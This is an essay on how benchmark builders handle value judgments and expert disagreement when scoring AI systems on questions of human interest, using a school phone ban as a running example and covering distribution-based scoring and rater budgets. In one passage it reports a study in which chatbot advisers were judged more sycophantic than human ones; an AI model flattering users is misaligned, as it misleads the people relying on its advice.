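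Values also enter research in ways that don't make a claim mixed. Someone may study commuting because they think it matters more than parking, which affects what they study but not what the results mean. Values can also affect how much evidence researchers demand. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk, meaning the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. If a drug may cause heart attacks, a regulator might reasonably act on fairly weak evidence, because people would die if the regulator ignored a true warning. Haidt and Rausch were discussing inductive risk when they interpreted the smartphone survey under three standards of proof.

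More data reduces inductive risk, but a mixed claim still depends on a value judgment. Even with perfect records of every commuter's moods, opinions and friendships, somebody would have to decide which of these make up well-being.

### Nagel's alternative

The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought scientists could avoid such judgments. In *The Structure of Science* (1961) he distinguished appraising from estimating. Appraising something means endorsing an ideal and judging whether the thing meets it, while estimating means judging how far it has the features the ideal describes. A physiologist can estimate how anaemic an animal is without saying that anaemia is bad. As Alexandrova reconstructs his proposal, researchers should turn each mixed claim into a conditional one, such as "If well-being is satisfaction with life, long commutes are associated with lower well-being." They can test this claim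 without accepting that well-being is satisfaction with life.

Alexandrova replies that somebody still has to choose which definition goes after "if". Researchers could use the definition accepted in the community they study, but its members disagree, and any rule for settling their disagreement is itself a value judgment. Researchers can't test every definition, because philosophers and religious traditions have proposed far more than three, including knowledge of God. Philosophers or voters could choose the definition and leave the measurement to scientists, but scientists would still have to make value judgments during the research, for instance when a psychologist decides which kinds of parental involvement are healthy.

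She also thinks this division of labour would waste what scientists know. Developmental psychologists came to regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being partly because they had seen how institutions harmed orphans. This is a good argument for having experts on a panel, since people who know the consequences of a policy often have better-informed values. It doesn't show that their values should override those of others who have learned the same facts.

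Fumagalli (2022), in *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being*, seeks a compromise between theorists who want philosophers to define well-being first and those who, like Alexandrova, want philosophy and measurement to develop together. He accepts that better instruments will remove some differences between measures, but others will remain because researchers disagree about what they are measuring, for example whether subjective well-being is only a feeling or also includes a person's attitude to their feelings.

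Nagel's conditional form is more useful to a benchmark builder than Alexandrova's criticism might suggest. "This policy is in people's interest" leaves open which people, over what period, compared with what, and what their interest consists in. A builder could replace it with "If pupils' interest is the average balance of their good and bad feelings over three years, a phone ban is in their interest." Later data could show this to be wrong, and an AI system could assess it without guessing how the panel defines interest. But a school board that reads the system's score will probably forget the condition, and the builder has still chosen to define interest by feelings rather than by friendship or freedom.

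### Alexandrova's three rules

Alexandrova thinks mixed claims belong in science but warns of two dangers. In the first, which she calls imposition, researchers use a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. In the second, inattention, researchers don't notice that they have made a value judgment. She recalls a British Treasury economist who told a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means". He had defined what is good for people by their willingness to pay, apparently without seeing that anyone might dispute that definition.

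To guard against both dangers, she proposes that researchers follow three rules.

1. Unearth the value presuppositions in methods and measures. Sometimes one sentence in a paper is enough, such as a statement that the study treats well-being as a favourable ratio of positive to negative emotions.
2. Check whether the claim survives disagreement about those values. If a finding holds on every main account of well-being, researchers don't have to choose between the accounts.
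3. If it doesn't survive, consult the relevant parties. These include scholars of well-being, the researchers doing the measuring, the policymakers who will use the results, and a representative sample of the people affected.

Claims about income fail her second test. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether economic growth promotes well-being depends on the measure. Her example for the third rule is the UK Office for National Statistics, which published its proposed measures of national well-being and asked the public what was missing. The final version combined happiness and life satisfaction with objective indicators such as life expectancy.

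Including nearly everything conveniently ends an argument about a list, but it doesn't help a school board that has to say yes or no. Alexandrova proposes that the parties deliberate and agree on their own voting rules, though she admits that this is expensive and may not work. Even if the consultation succeeds, it justifies the answer only for the community that took part.

Under her rules, a panel judging whether a phone ban is in pupils' interest should say what it means by "interest" and check whether its answer changes under other accounts of the term. If it does, the panel should bring in pupils, parents and teachers before anyone treats the answer as ground truth.

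### Where values enter a consensus benchmark

A builder makes value judgments before any expert answers a question, starting with what to ask. Capraro and colleagues' panel considered 26 possible harms of phones and no benefits. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, combines everyday dilemmas, such as what to say about a friend's unappealing meal, cases in which an AI system has to ration scarce medicine, and cases from ethics literature and debating competitions. One part of the test allots 30 scenarios to each of five moral theories. This is a sensible way to cover a range of views, but it is still a decision about which theories deserve attention and how much.

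Value judgments can also enter through the wording of the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models label HealthBench's consensus criteria as factual, procedural or normative. The 30 distinct texts contained 74 separate criteria, and by majority vote the models labelled 70.3 percent of them normative. The models agreed about 80 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent expected by chance, so kappa was only 0.43. Gemini 3 Pro labelled 70.6 percent of the criteria normative and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 91.2 percent. The exact share is therefore uncertain, and the only value judgment in some criteria may be a word like "appropriate". But all three models labelled most of the criteria normative, even though readers could easily take the rubric for a list of medical facts.

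Physicians disagreed only slightly more often on criteria with more normative wording. An increase of one standard deviation in the normative share raised the odds of disagreement by about 22 percent, which would take the disagreement rate from 22.5 to about 26 percent. The normative share, criterion length and answer length together explained only 1.2 percent of the variation in disagreement. A builder can't find value judgments just by looking for criteria that experts disagree on, because physicians who share a view of good care will apply a value-laden criterion consistently. The three psychiatrists' disagreement about disclaimers was unusual in revealing their different values.

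Choosing the experts also means choosing values. The Children and Screens council consisted of researchers and clinicians, who might give more weight to health than a panel of civil liberties lawyers or fourteen-year-olds would. The Global Burden of Disease study's switch from health professionals to the public may be another example, though the study changed its question at the same time.

Finally, the same expert answers can produce different results depending on the rule for merging them. Suppose three panelists agree that a phone ban is in pupils' interest only if it raises their well-being and the loss of freedom is acceptable.

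| Panelist | Raises well-being? | Loss of freedom acceptable? | In pupils' interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The builder of the key will enter "no" if they merge the panelists' verdicts, but "yes" if they merge the panelists' answers to the two underlying questions and then draw the conclusion. The panelists hold the same views either way and have made no mistake in logic, and no fact about phones determines which rule is right. HealthBench's rubrics involve a similar choice because they add together the points for different criteria, so an accurate dose can make up for a cold tone.

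### Experts on values

If expert answers contain value judgments, a builder might recruit people who specialise in them. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) quotes the philosopher Peter Singer's argument for this, which is that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments and has plenty of time to gather information should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without these advantages. People trust anyone who has studied a subject for much the same reason. Some philosophers add that taking moral advice from someone who knows better is no more wrong than taking directions.

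David Archard argues that moral philosophers are not moral experts, because their theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know and use. Gordon (2014) rejects this argument in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!* Archard's point seems to prove less than he wants, because a grammarian also starts from ordinary usage and can still notice inconsistencies that most speakers miss. But a grammarian who concluded that nearly everyone spoke their own language wrongly would need to explain why, and so would an ethicist who overruled nearly everyone about what makes a life go well.

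Schuster and Kilov raise the more practical problem of how to identify moral experts. A laboratory can examine a sample of a mole that two dermatologists disagree about, but no comparable test exists for two ethicists who disagree about whether a patient's refusal of treatment should stand. A builder therefore can't give ethicists the kind of calibration questions that Cooke gives scientists. MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts, could not learn from two trainers who disagreed.

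Collecting more opinions doesn't solve this. Schuster and Kilov imagine a society that glorifies youth and wrongly thinks it right to endanger old people to protect young ones. An AI system trained on its members' judgments would learn the mistake no matter how many members it learned from. They also distinguish two reasons for accepting a verdict one disagrees with: it is likely to be correct, or it comes from a fair procedure, as an election result does. A panel of ethicists chosen by an AI company has not been through any such procedure, so a user who doubts its expertise has neither reason to accept its answer.

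Dowding discusses a more modest idea of ethical expertise, in which ethicists do not know better than others what is moral but can give a considered response to problems raised by new technology. On this view, a builder could use ethicists to find the value judgments in an item but not to settle them.

### Splits among philosophers

Philosophers' own disagreements make it harder to use them as an answer key. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, report the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* includes these answers, where "accept" and "lean towards" count together and some questions allowed more than one choice:

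| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which general theory of ethics? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Is it permissible to eat animals and animal products? | Both 48%, only animal products 26%, neither 18% |
| Should one push a man off a footbridge to save five others? | No 56%, yes 22% |
| Would you enter the experience machine? | No 77%, yes 13% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No 75%, yes 18% |
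| Is abortion permissible in the first trimester, without special circumstances? | Yes 82%, no 13% |

Virtue ethicists start from good character, deontologists from duties and rights, and consequentialists from results. No theory had a majority, and a third of the respondents gave some other answer. The respondents came from every part of philosophy, so specialists in ethics may be either more or less united.

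The experience machine is an imaginary device that would give a person whatever experiences they wanted while cutting them off from the real world. If a good life were only a matter of feeling good, as hedonism holds, there would be a strong case for entering it. Most philosophers would refuse, which is some evidence that they reject hedonism, although a person could also refuse because others depend on them. A builder who scores policies only by reported feelings uses an account of well-being that most philosophers probably think is incomplete. The survey doesn't show what else the score should include or how much weight to give it.

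### Ratings of moral advice from AI

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that researchers mainly test whether models match human judgments. Other researchers avoid the need for a correct answer by asking people which advice they prefer.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compares GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, his New York Times column. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model of style. Members of the public, business students and 17 experts (academics and clergy) then judged the advice without knowing who had written it. On a seven-point scale of usefulness, the AI's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference well within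 chance. When participants had to choose between the two, they picked the AI's advice 57 percent of the time.

Only 11 experts made this choice, and they picked it 55.5 percent of the time. That result is compatible with a true preference from about 34 to 75 percent, so it is weak evidence about whether experts consider GPT-4 as good as Appiah.

In their main experiment, with 642 members of the public, Meincke and colleagues varied what participants knew:

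| What participants saw | Share of choices for AI |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

The first rise is hard to interpret because the groups answered different questions. People who had seen only the dilemma said whom they would rather ask, while the other two groups said which advice was more useful. Those two groups differed only in whether they saw the sources, so the cause of the second rise is clear. Meincke and colleagues treat the remaining reluctance as aversion to algorithms. But someone may want moral advice from a person who has been married or has buried a parent, and that preference isn't obviously a mistake.

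Usefulness is also different from correctness. Two answers can both help a reader think through a dilemma while recommending opposite things, and a well-written answer can be helpful and wrong. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni et al., 2024) found that American adults who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above people's on almost every dimension, including trustworthiness. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that undergraduates wrote the human answers and attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to writing style.

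High ratings don't necessarily mean that people follow the advice, either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a donation with an AI chatbot, with another person, or not at all. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups.

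Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict looks more promising. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) revisits a set of 1,000 dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written detailed rubrics, and concludes that earlier researchers had overstated the models' weaknesses. Philosophers are probably better at spotting considerations an answer has missed than at proving which answer is right, so grading the reasoning makes better use of their expertise. But deciding which considerations a good answer must mention is also partly a value judgment.

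### An audit of the phone-ban item

Suppose a panel agrees that a full-day phone ban is in pupils' interest. A builder can test how much that verdict depends on values by separating the factual claims from the weight given to each consideration, then varying the weights.

The builder starts with the factual claims. This illustration assumes that a ban lowers pupils' well-being by 0.20 standard deviations in its first year and raises it by 0.16 in each of the next two, for a three-year gain of 0.12. These figures simplify Allcott and colleagues' results. The illustration also assumes a gain in test scores of 0.01 a year, as Burland and colleagues estimated, and a 16 percent rise in suspensions in the first year only. If the school normally has 10 suspensions a year per 100 pupils, an invented figure, the rise is 0.016 suspensions per pupil.

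The weights say how much each effect matters compared with one standard deviation of well-being for one year:

total = 0.12 + (t × 0.03) − (s × 0.016) − (f × 3)

Here t is the value of one standard deviation in test scores, s is the cost of one suspension, and f is the cost of a year's lost freedom to a pupil, beyond any effect on how the pupil feels. All the weights are invented:

| Values | t | s | f | Total | Verdict |
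|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.134 | Yes |
| Test scores don't matter | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.104 | Yes |
| A suspension is five times as bad | 1 | 5 | 0 | +0.070 | Yes |
| Lost freedom has a small cost of its own | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.016 | No |

The verdict hardly depends on test scores. Suspensions would change it only if one suspension is worse than having well-being a full standard deviation lower for about nine years, which few people would accept. But the verdict also changes if a year of lost freedom is worse than a fall in well-being of about 0.045 standard deviations, less than a quarter of the fall assumed for the first year. A hedonist would give lost freedom no weight of its own, because pupils' reported feelings already include any distress about losing a phone, but someone who thinks choosing for oneself is part of a good life would give it some.

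The audit also shows that a pupil in the final year of school gets the bad first year of the ban and none of the later gains, for a total of about −0.21 on the starting weights. The ban can therefore be in pupils' interest on average but against the interest of every pupil who is about to leave. Adding up the effects assumes that a gain to one pupil can compensate for a loss to another. Someone who gives priority to pupils without friends at school would reject the formula whatever its weights.

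The facts need the same treatment. If the later gain were 0.08 a year instead of 0.16, the total would fall to −0.026 with the starting weights, and the verdict would change without any disagreement about values. The builder would then know that the item depends on one forecast, one judgment about freedom, and a decision about which pupils to count, none of which is recorded in an unexplained "yes" in the answer key.

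The quality of an audit depends on its range of weights. If the same nine clinicians choose the range, they may never consider giving weight to lost freedom, so the weights should come partly from the people Alexandrova wants researchers to consult. A builder also cannot include every weight that anyone might hold, since some set of values will overturn almost any verdict. Deciding which weights are reasonable is also a value judgment, but one that is much easier to publish and criticise.

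### Agreement among people with different values

Agreement between experts with different theories of well-being can protect against hidden value judgments. If a hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective list theorist all think that treating a child's toothache is in the child's interest, the answer doesn't depend on any one of their theories. This applies Alexandrova's second rule to people instead of measures. A builder who wants a reliable answer key should therefore start with questions like the toothache one and leave questions like phone bans for later.

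Philosophers' views on abortion both support this defence and show its limits. Only 13 percent of those who answered thought first-trimester abortion impermissible in ordinary circumstances. If the three ethical camps made up the same shares of these respondents as of the whole survey, that 13 percent would be less than half the size of even the smallest camp, so the agreement would extend across the main ethical theories. But 67 percent of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards atheism and 19 percent towards theism, so a panel can be varied in ethical theory and much less varied in religion. Anyone who thinks religious belief bears on the question has reason to ask whether a panel with a different religious mix would agree as much.

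The panel's members therefore have to hold different values on the point in dispute. Economists who disagree about taxes may all think alike about a teenager's privacy, and a school board then couldn't tell from their agreement about phones whether they had given privacy too little weight. The members must also mean the same thing by "interest", as Miller's condition of social calibration requires.

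Alexandrova doubts that variety is enough even then. Science has several definitions of well-being, and researchers often choose among them out of convenience or habit, without anyone asking what the choice implies. A varied panel that votes by questionnaire can do the same. Its members need to state their assumptions and have them challenged by others, some of whom should have something to lose. The children in Allcott and colleagues' survey opposed a phone ban on average, despite the benefits they expected from it. A panel without anyone who shares that view could unanimously answer "yes" without discussing what the children thought they would be giving up.

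## Scoring methods that keep expert disagreement

Even a panel that has consulted pupils and challenged its own assumptions will often disagree. If the answer key holds only one answer per item, an AI system loses as much credit for choosing an answer that 45 percent of the panel gave as for choosing one that nobody gave. A benchmark builder can avoid this by keeping every panelist's answer and scoring the system against the full distribution.

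### Scoring against the whole spread

For this, the system has to give a percentage for each possible answer. The builder can ask for the percentages directly, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. Cross-entropy then measures how badly the system's percentages fit the panel's:

cross-entropy = −Σ (panel's share × ln(system's share)), summed over the answers

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a lower score is better. Suppose 55 percent of a panel say a phone ban is in pupils' interest, 30 percent say it isn't and 15 percent are uncertain.

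| System's percentages (yes / no / uncertain) | Favours the modal answer? | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 55 / 30 / 15 | Yes | 0.97 |
| 40 / 45 / 15 | No | 1.03 |
| Equal thirds | No preference | 1.10 |
| 97 / 2 / 1 | Yes | 1.88 |

The last score is 0.55 × 0.03 + 0.30 × 3.91 + 0.15 × 4.61. Nearly all of it comes from the 45 percent of panelists whose answers the system gave very low percentages. An ordinary answer key would give the first and last systems the same mark, but under cross-entropy the last one does worse than a system that divides its percentages equally among the answers.

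No system can score below 0.97 on this item because the panel is divided, whereas the best possible score on a unanimous item is 0. To compare items, builders often subtract each item's best possible score from the system's score. The difference is the KL divergence, which is 0.91 for the overconfident system.

Cross-entropy gives an infinitely bad score to a system that assigns 0 percent to an answer that even one panelist chose. The Brier score avoids this by using the squared differences between the system's percentages and the panel's. Under both measures, a system does best on average by reporting its actual estimate of the panel's split.

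A model scored against the same annotators it was trained on could do well by learning their quirks. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) checked for this by training models on the answers of 80 of 100 annotators and scoring them against the other 20, and its conclusions held.

### More items or more raters

Measuring how experts split on an item requires more experts than finding the majority view. If experts split 70 to 30 and a benchmark builder asks two of them, the two will agree 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and the item will appear settled. Most HealthBench cases had exactly two graders. With 20 experts, the measured split would typically be off by about 10 percentage points, and with 100, by about 5.

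Experts are expensive to hire, so more raters per item usually means fewer items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, studies this trade-off with a simulator built from real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. The simulator generates human ratings and two AI models, one worse by design. The team varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and checked when a test could reliably distinguish the two models.

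The table gives the smallest total that worked for each dataset and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that total. To compare whole spreads of votes, it uses total variation, the share of votes that would have to move to turn one spread into the other.

| Dataset | Majority answer: total ratings | Raters per item | Whole spread: total ratings | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
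| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language in 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets: point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets: change of job | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Using the wrong number of raters per item for a scoring method can make it harder to identify the better model. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings and majority scoring, the better model scored higher in 86 percent of runs when 2,500 items had one rater each, but in only 23 percent when ten items had 250 raters each. When total variation was used to score the same ten items, the better model scored higher in 87 percent of runs.

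The rater counts in the right-hand column leave too few items for a practical test of human interest. A thousand ratings at 120 per item cover about eight items, and 250 ratings at 240 per item cover one. That may be enough to separate two simulated models, but eight questions are too few for a subject that ranges from toothache to phone bans. The margins of error for total variation were also narrowest with one to eight raters per item, which suggests using more items with fewer raters each.

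Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, give more practical advice based on the same study. They say the usual one to five raters are often too few, and builders who care about the range of opinion often need more than ten per item. They also say about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough, which would allow 20 experts to rate each of 50 items. At 20 physicians per case, HealthBench's grades would have covered about 3,000 cases, roughly a tenth of the actual number.

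These numbers are a starting point, because Pandita and colleagues did not collect new ratings to confirm them and most of their raters were not specialists. Comparing two models of nearly equal quality would also need a larger budget.

### AI models on questions without consensus

A builder who has measured disagreement among experts may still lose that information by using an AI model as the grader. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, assembled about 900 questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas, unsolved scientific problems, matters of taste and political controversies. Where human answers were available, the study generally kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70 percent support.

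Five models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were given the questions in several roles. As answerers, they could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. As judges, they either compared two short essays arguing opposite sides or scored each essay out of ten. In debates, two copies of a model argued for three rounds and a third copy chose the winner or declared a tie.

The models were often neutral when answering questions but much less often when comparing essays. The share of neutral results fell by 79 to 96 percentage points on controversial questions, depending on the model, and by 34 to 69 points on moral dilemmas. Debate also reduced neutrality on controversial questions, by 35 to 75 points. Marking essays separately had mixed effects. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was more neutral on moral dilemmas when marking essays this way than when answering questions.

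Radharapu and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that models' neutrality as answerers may be a facade. A judge can prefer the better-argued essay without taking its side, and the researchers also found that judges put reasoning and presentation ahead of the position taken. The result still matters for scoring, because a grader that picks a winner between two defensible answers penalises the system that wrote the other one for a disagreement that the panel would have recognised.

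In early trials, GPT-4o tended to pick a side unless the prompt offered a neutral option. Newer models may behave differently, but including the option takes almost no effort.

### Keeping raters and groups separate

A 55/30/15 split shows what share of the experts gave each answer, but not which experts gave it. The school board would want to know if the 30 percent were mostly the panelists who work with disabled pupils.

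*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) keeps this information by training a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new online comment for toxicity. The user then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women from particular ethnic groups. The software repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and combines the ratings into a verdict. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict.

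Eighteen moderators of online communities used the method to design juries. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset's mix of annotators implied, and this changed 14 percent of the classifications. The method's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. The method therefore reflects individuals better than an average does, but its votes are still predictions, and these would be harder to make for a panel of nine clinicians than for thousands of annotators.

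With a small panel, a builder can more simply keep a separate answer key for each expert or group. Each AI system would then get three scores, one from the key of each psychiatrist who disagreed about disclaimers. If one system leads on all three keys, the disagreement doesn't affect which system ranks first. If the leader differs between keys, the builder can report which system scores highest under each clinical outlook.

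Not all statistical methods that model individual raters preserve minority views. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates each rater's tendency to be strict, lenient or careless, and gives an AI answer partial credit according to the probability that it is correct. This works well when a rater is careless. But the method assumes that each answer has one true quality level, so it can treat a psychiatrist with unusual values as unreliable. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that it could obscure genuine minority views.

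### Experts on facts, affected people on weights

In a split panel, experts forecast what a policy will do, and the people it affects say how much each effect matters. The Global Burden of Disease study already divides the work roughly this way.

For the phone ban, researchers would forecast changes in well-being, test scores and suspensions, and pupils would say how much they mind losing the freedom to use their phones. If 60 of 100 pupils rated this loss below the level at which the verdict changed in the audit of values, and 40 above it, the key would record a 60/40 split. A builder could then score an AI system's forecasts against later data and its account of pupils' priorities against the survey, so that a mistake in one would not affect the score for the other.

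Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply a similar idea to existing AI benchmarks, which usually count every item equally. They used a survey that asked 1,500 workers which of their tasks they wanted AI to take over and where they wanted to stay involved. An AI model, checked by people, linked each benchmark item to kinds of work. Few items involved the work that workers most wanted AI to improve, and mathematics items were especially unlikely to.

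Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are a value judgment and leave out consumers, students and others. Any split panel has the same problem. A phone ban also affects parents and teachers, for example, and somebody has to decide how much their weights count against pupils'. Forecasting effects and weighting them can also overlap, because researchers choose which effects to forecast, and nobody can give weight to an effect that isn't on the list.

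### Tests of whether the winner changes

The extra work of keeping expert disagreement in the scoring matters most if it changes which AI system ranks highest. Several tests suggest that it can, although they concern chat, X-rays, toxic language and emotional speech, not expert judgments of human interest.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two unnamed models at once and choose between them. Across 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55, and in Britain it dropped from second to tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro still ranked first overall with 95.6 percent probability, so a model with a large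 enough lead can come first despite the differences between groups.

Whether people or AI models score higher can also depend on how much experts agree. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled. In spotting medical devices such as tubes, the three radiologists scored 0.98 out of 1 where the five agreed, more than 0.22 ahead of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Where the five had split 3–2, the three radiologists scored 0.72 and the models averaged 0.76.

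The models had not become better at reading difficult X-rays. The answer key had become a poor test of skill, as it had on the questions that split economists. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, which anyone who has the individual votes can do. They add that an adjudicator's ruling on a split item is only one more opinion, since another adjudicator might have ruled differently.

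How much raters appear to disagree also depends on how they are allowed to answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared the usual method, in which each rater must pick one answer, with letting raters tick every answer they find reasonable. If two physicians both think an answer could pass or fail, the usual method may force them into opposite votes, so that they appear to disagree. In an earlier version of the study, the team used the usual method to choose among AI judges of toxic language, and the judge it selected performed as much as 34 percent worse than the one selected by their own approach. In the final version, which had more tasks and models, the figure was up to 31 percent.

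Scoring against the full spread of votes sometimes separates systems that scoring against the most common answer cannot. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) compares models trained on listeners' most common answer with models trained on all their votes. The two kinds were nearly tied at predicting the most common answer, scoring 0.731 and 0.736. On KL divergence from the full spread, where lower is better, they scored 1.223 and 0.510, so the models trained on all the votes were far better at predicting disagreement.

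The scoring method makes little difference where raters mostly agree. Bonagiri and colleagues repeatedly dropped some raters and checked whether the ranking of AI systems changed. Majority voting was the least stable method on a set of chatbot answers where raters were unanimous only 16.6 percent of the time. On a set with 78.4 percent unanimity, every method gave the same ranking, but this was an easy test because there were only two systems to rank. A builder with a limited budget could therefore start with a few raters per item and add more only where they disagree.

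### Practical safeguards

The spread of expert votes can go out of date, so each entry in the answer key should include its date, the panel's votes, the evidence the panelists relied on, and a review date. An item on phone bans and test scores needs review within months, while one on treating toothache can wait for years. When the builder issues a new version of the key, rescoring older AI systems on it keeps the results comparable. If an important study appears between reviews, the builder can suspend the affected item until the panel votes again.

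Some items should stay unpublished, because models can learn public votes such as the Chicago panel's. But outsiders can't check unpublished items for value judgments in the wording. A builder can show current items to independent reviewers in confidence and publish them after retiring them from the test.

The key should also allow "no consensus" as an answer, without rewarding systems that always give it. Scoring by percentages does both. A system that divides its percentages equally gets 1.10 on every three-answer item, which is close to the best possible score when the panel splits 55/30/15 but far from the best possible 0.23 when it splits 95/3/2. The builder should still record why there is no consensus, since having too little evidence is different from disagreeing about values.

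Finally, some items should be about outcomes that will later be known. A builder could ask the panel and the AI systems to forecast pupils' well-being in the fourth year of a ban, seal the forecasts, and score everyone when the data arrive. These scores can show that a system is more accurate than the panel, which agreement scores cannot do because of their ceiling. If that system also disagrees with the panel on related factual items, the builder has a reason to recheck the answer key.

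### Matching a spread is still matching opinion

These methods still measure how well a system matches the panel's opinions, as scoring against the majority does, and the whole panel may be wrong.

The objection is correct for questions of fact. Suppose that in 1980, 95 percent of specialists blamed stomach ulcers on acid and 5 percent on bacteria. A system that copied this split would have a cross-entropy of 0.20. One that gave bacteria a 50 percent chance would get 0.69, and one that was 95 percent sure of bacteria would get 2.85, so systems closer to the truth would score worse. Ying and colleagues favour scoring against distributions for subjective questions such as humour, but they say that copying human errors may be counterproductive where a question has a correct answer.

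The spread of votes also doesn't measure uncertainty. If 100 experts each think a ban has a 60 percent chance of helping and must answer yes or no, all 100 may say yes. A system that sensibly answers 60 percent would then lose points because the panel was unanimous. Conversely, some splits come from carelessness, which isn't useful for a system to predict. Asking experts for probabilities would reduce the first problem, and having some of them answer the same items twice would show how large the second is.

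The best reply to the objection is to ask two separate questions. The first, "What share of specialists would say that acid causes most ulcers?", should be scored against a survey, because it is about specialists' opinions. The second, "What causes most ulcers?", needs evidence from outside the panel. In 1980, a system could have accurately answered "95 percent" to the first and "probably bacteria" to the second without contradicting itself, and the builder would not have penalised it for disagreeing with the experts.

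This reply is weaker on questions of value. A system can correctly report that 60 of 100 pupils would accept the ban, but that doesn't show that accepting it is right. The score measures knowledge of what people value, and builders should label it that way.

### When a system has to act

Another objection is that a record of every view gives no guidance to a system that must act. A content filter either removes a comment or leaves it up, and a school either locks phones away or doesn't. Gordon and colleagues make this point against models that only predict a distribution. Radharapu and colleagues also accept that neutrality is sometimes the wrong response, for instance to a question about whether alcohol is legal, where the answer depends on the country.

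The spread of expert answers can give better guidance than a single answer. Suppose a patient describes chest pain, and 55 percent of doctors would wait, 30 percent would book an appointment that week and 15 percent would send the patient to hospital now. Suppose also that each share is roughly the chance that the course is right, and that a needless hospital visit does 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency does 20. Waiting then has an expected harm of at least 0.15 × 20, or 3, while going to hospital has an expected harm of 0.85 × 1, or 0.85. With these invented numbers the patient should go to hospital, although 85 percent of the doctors would not have sent them. Scoring against only the most common answer would count that advice as wrong.

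Somebody has to set the penalties used in the calculation and, where people disagree about values, choose a rule for combining their views. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats this as a problem of social choice, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. This makes annotators voters as well as imperfect sources of evidence about a truth. The rule could be a majority vote, a jury with reserved seats, or a veto for the people most affected. The builder should publish the rule and score how well a system follows it separately from how well it predicts the spread of views.

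Often the AI system doesn't have to decide. If a school board asks about a phone ban, the system can report that the panel split 55/30/15, mostly over pupils' freedom, and describe what researchers expect to happen to suspensions in the first year. The board still has to vote, but the public can question its members about their reasons and remove them at the next election.
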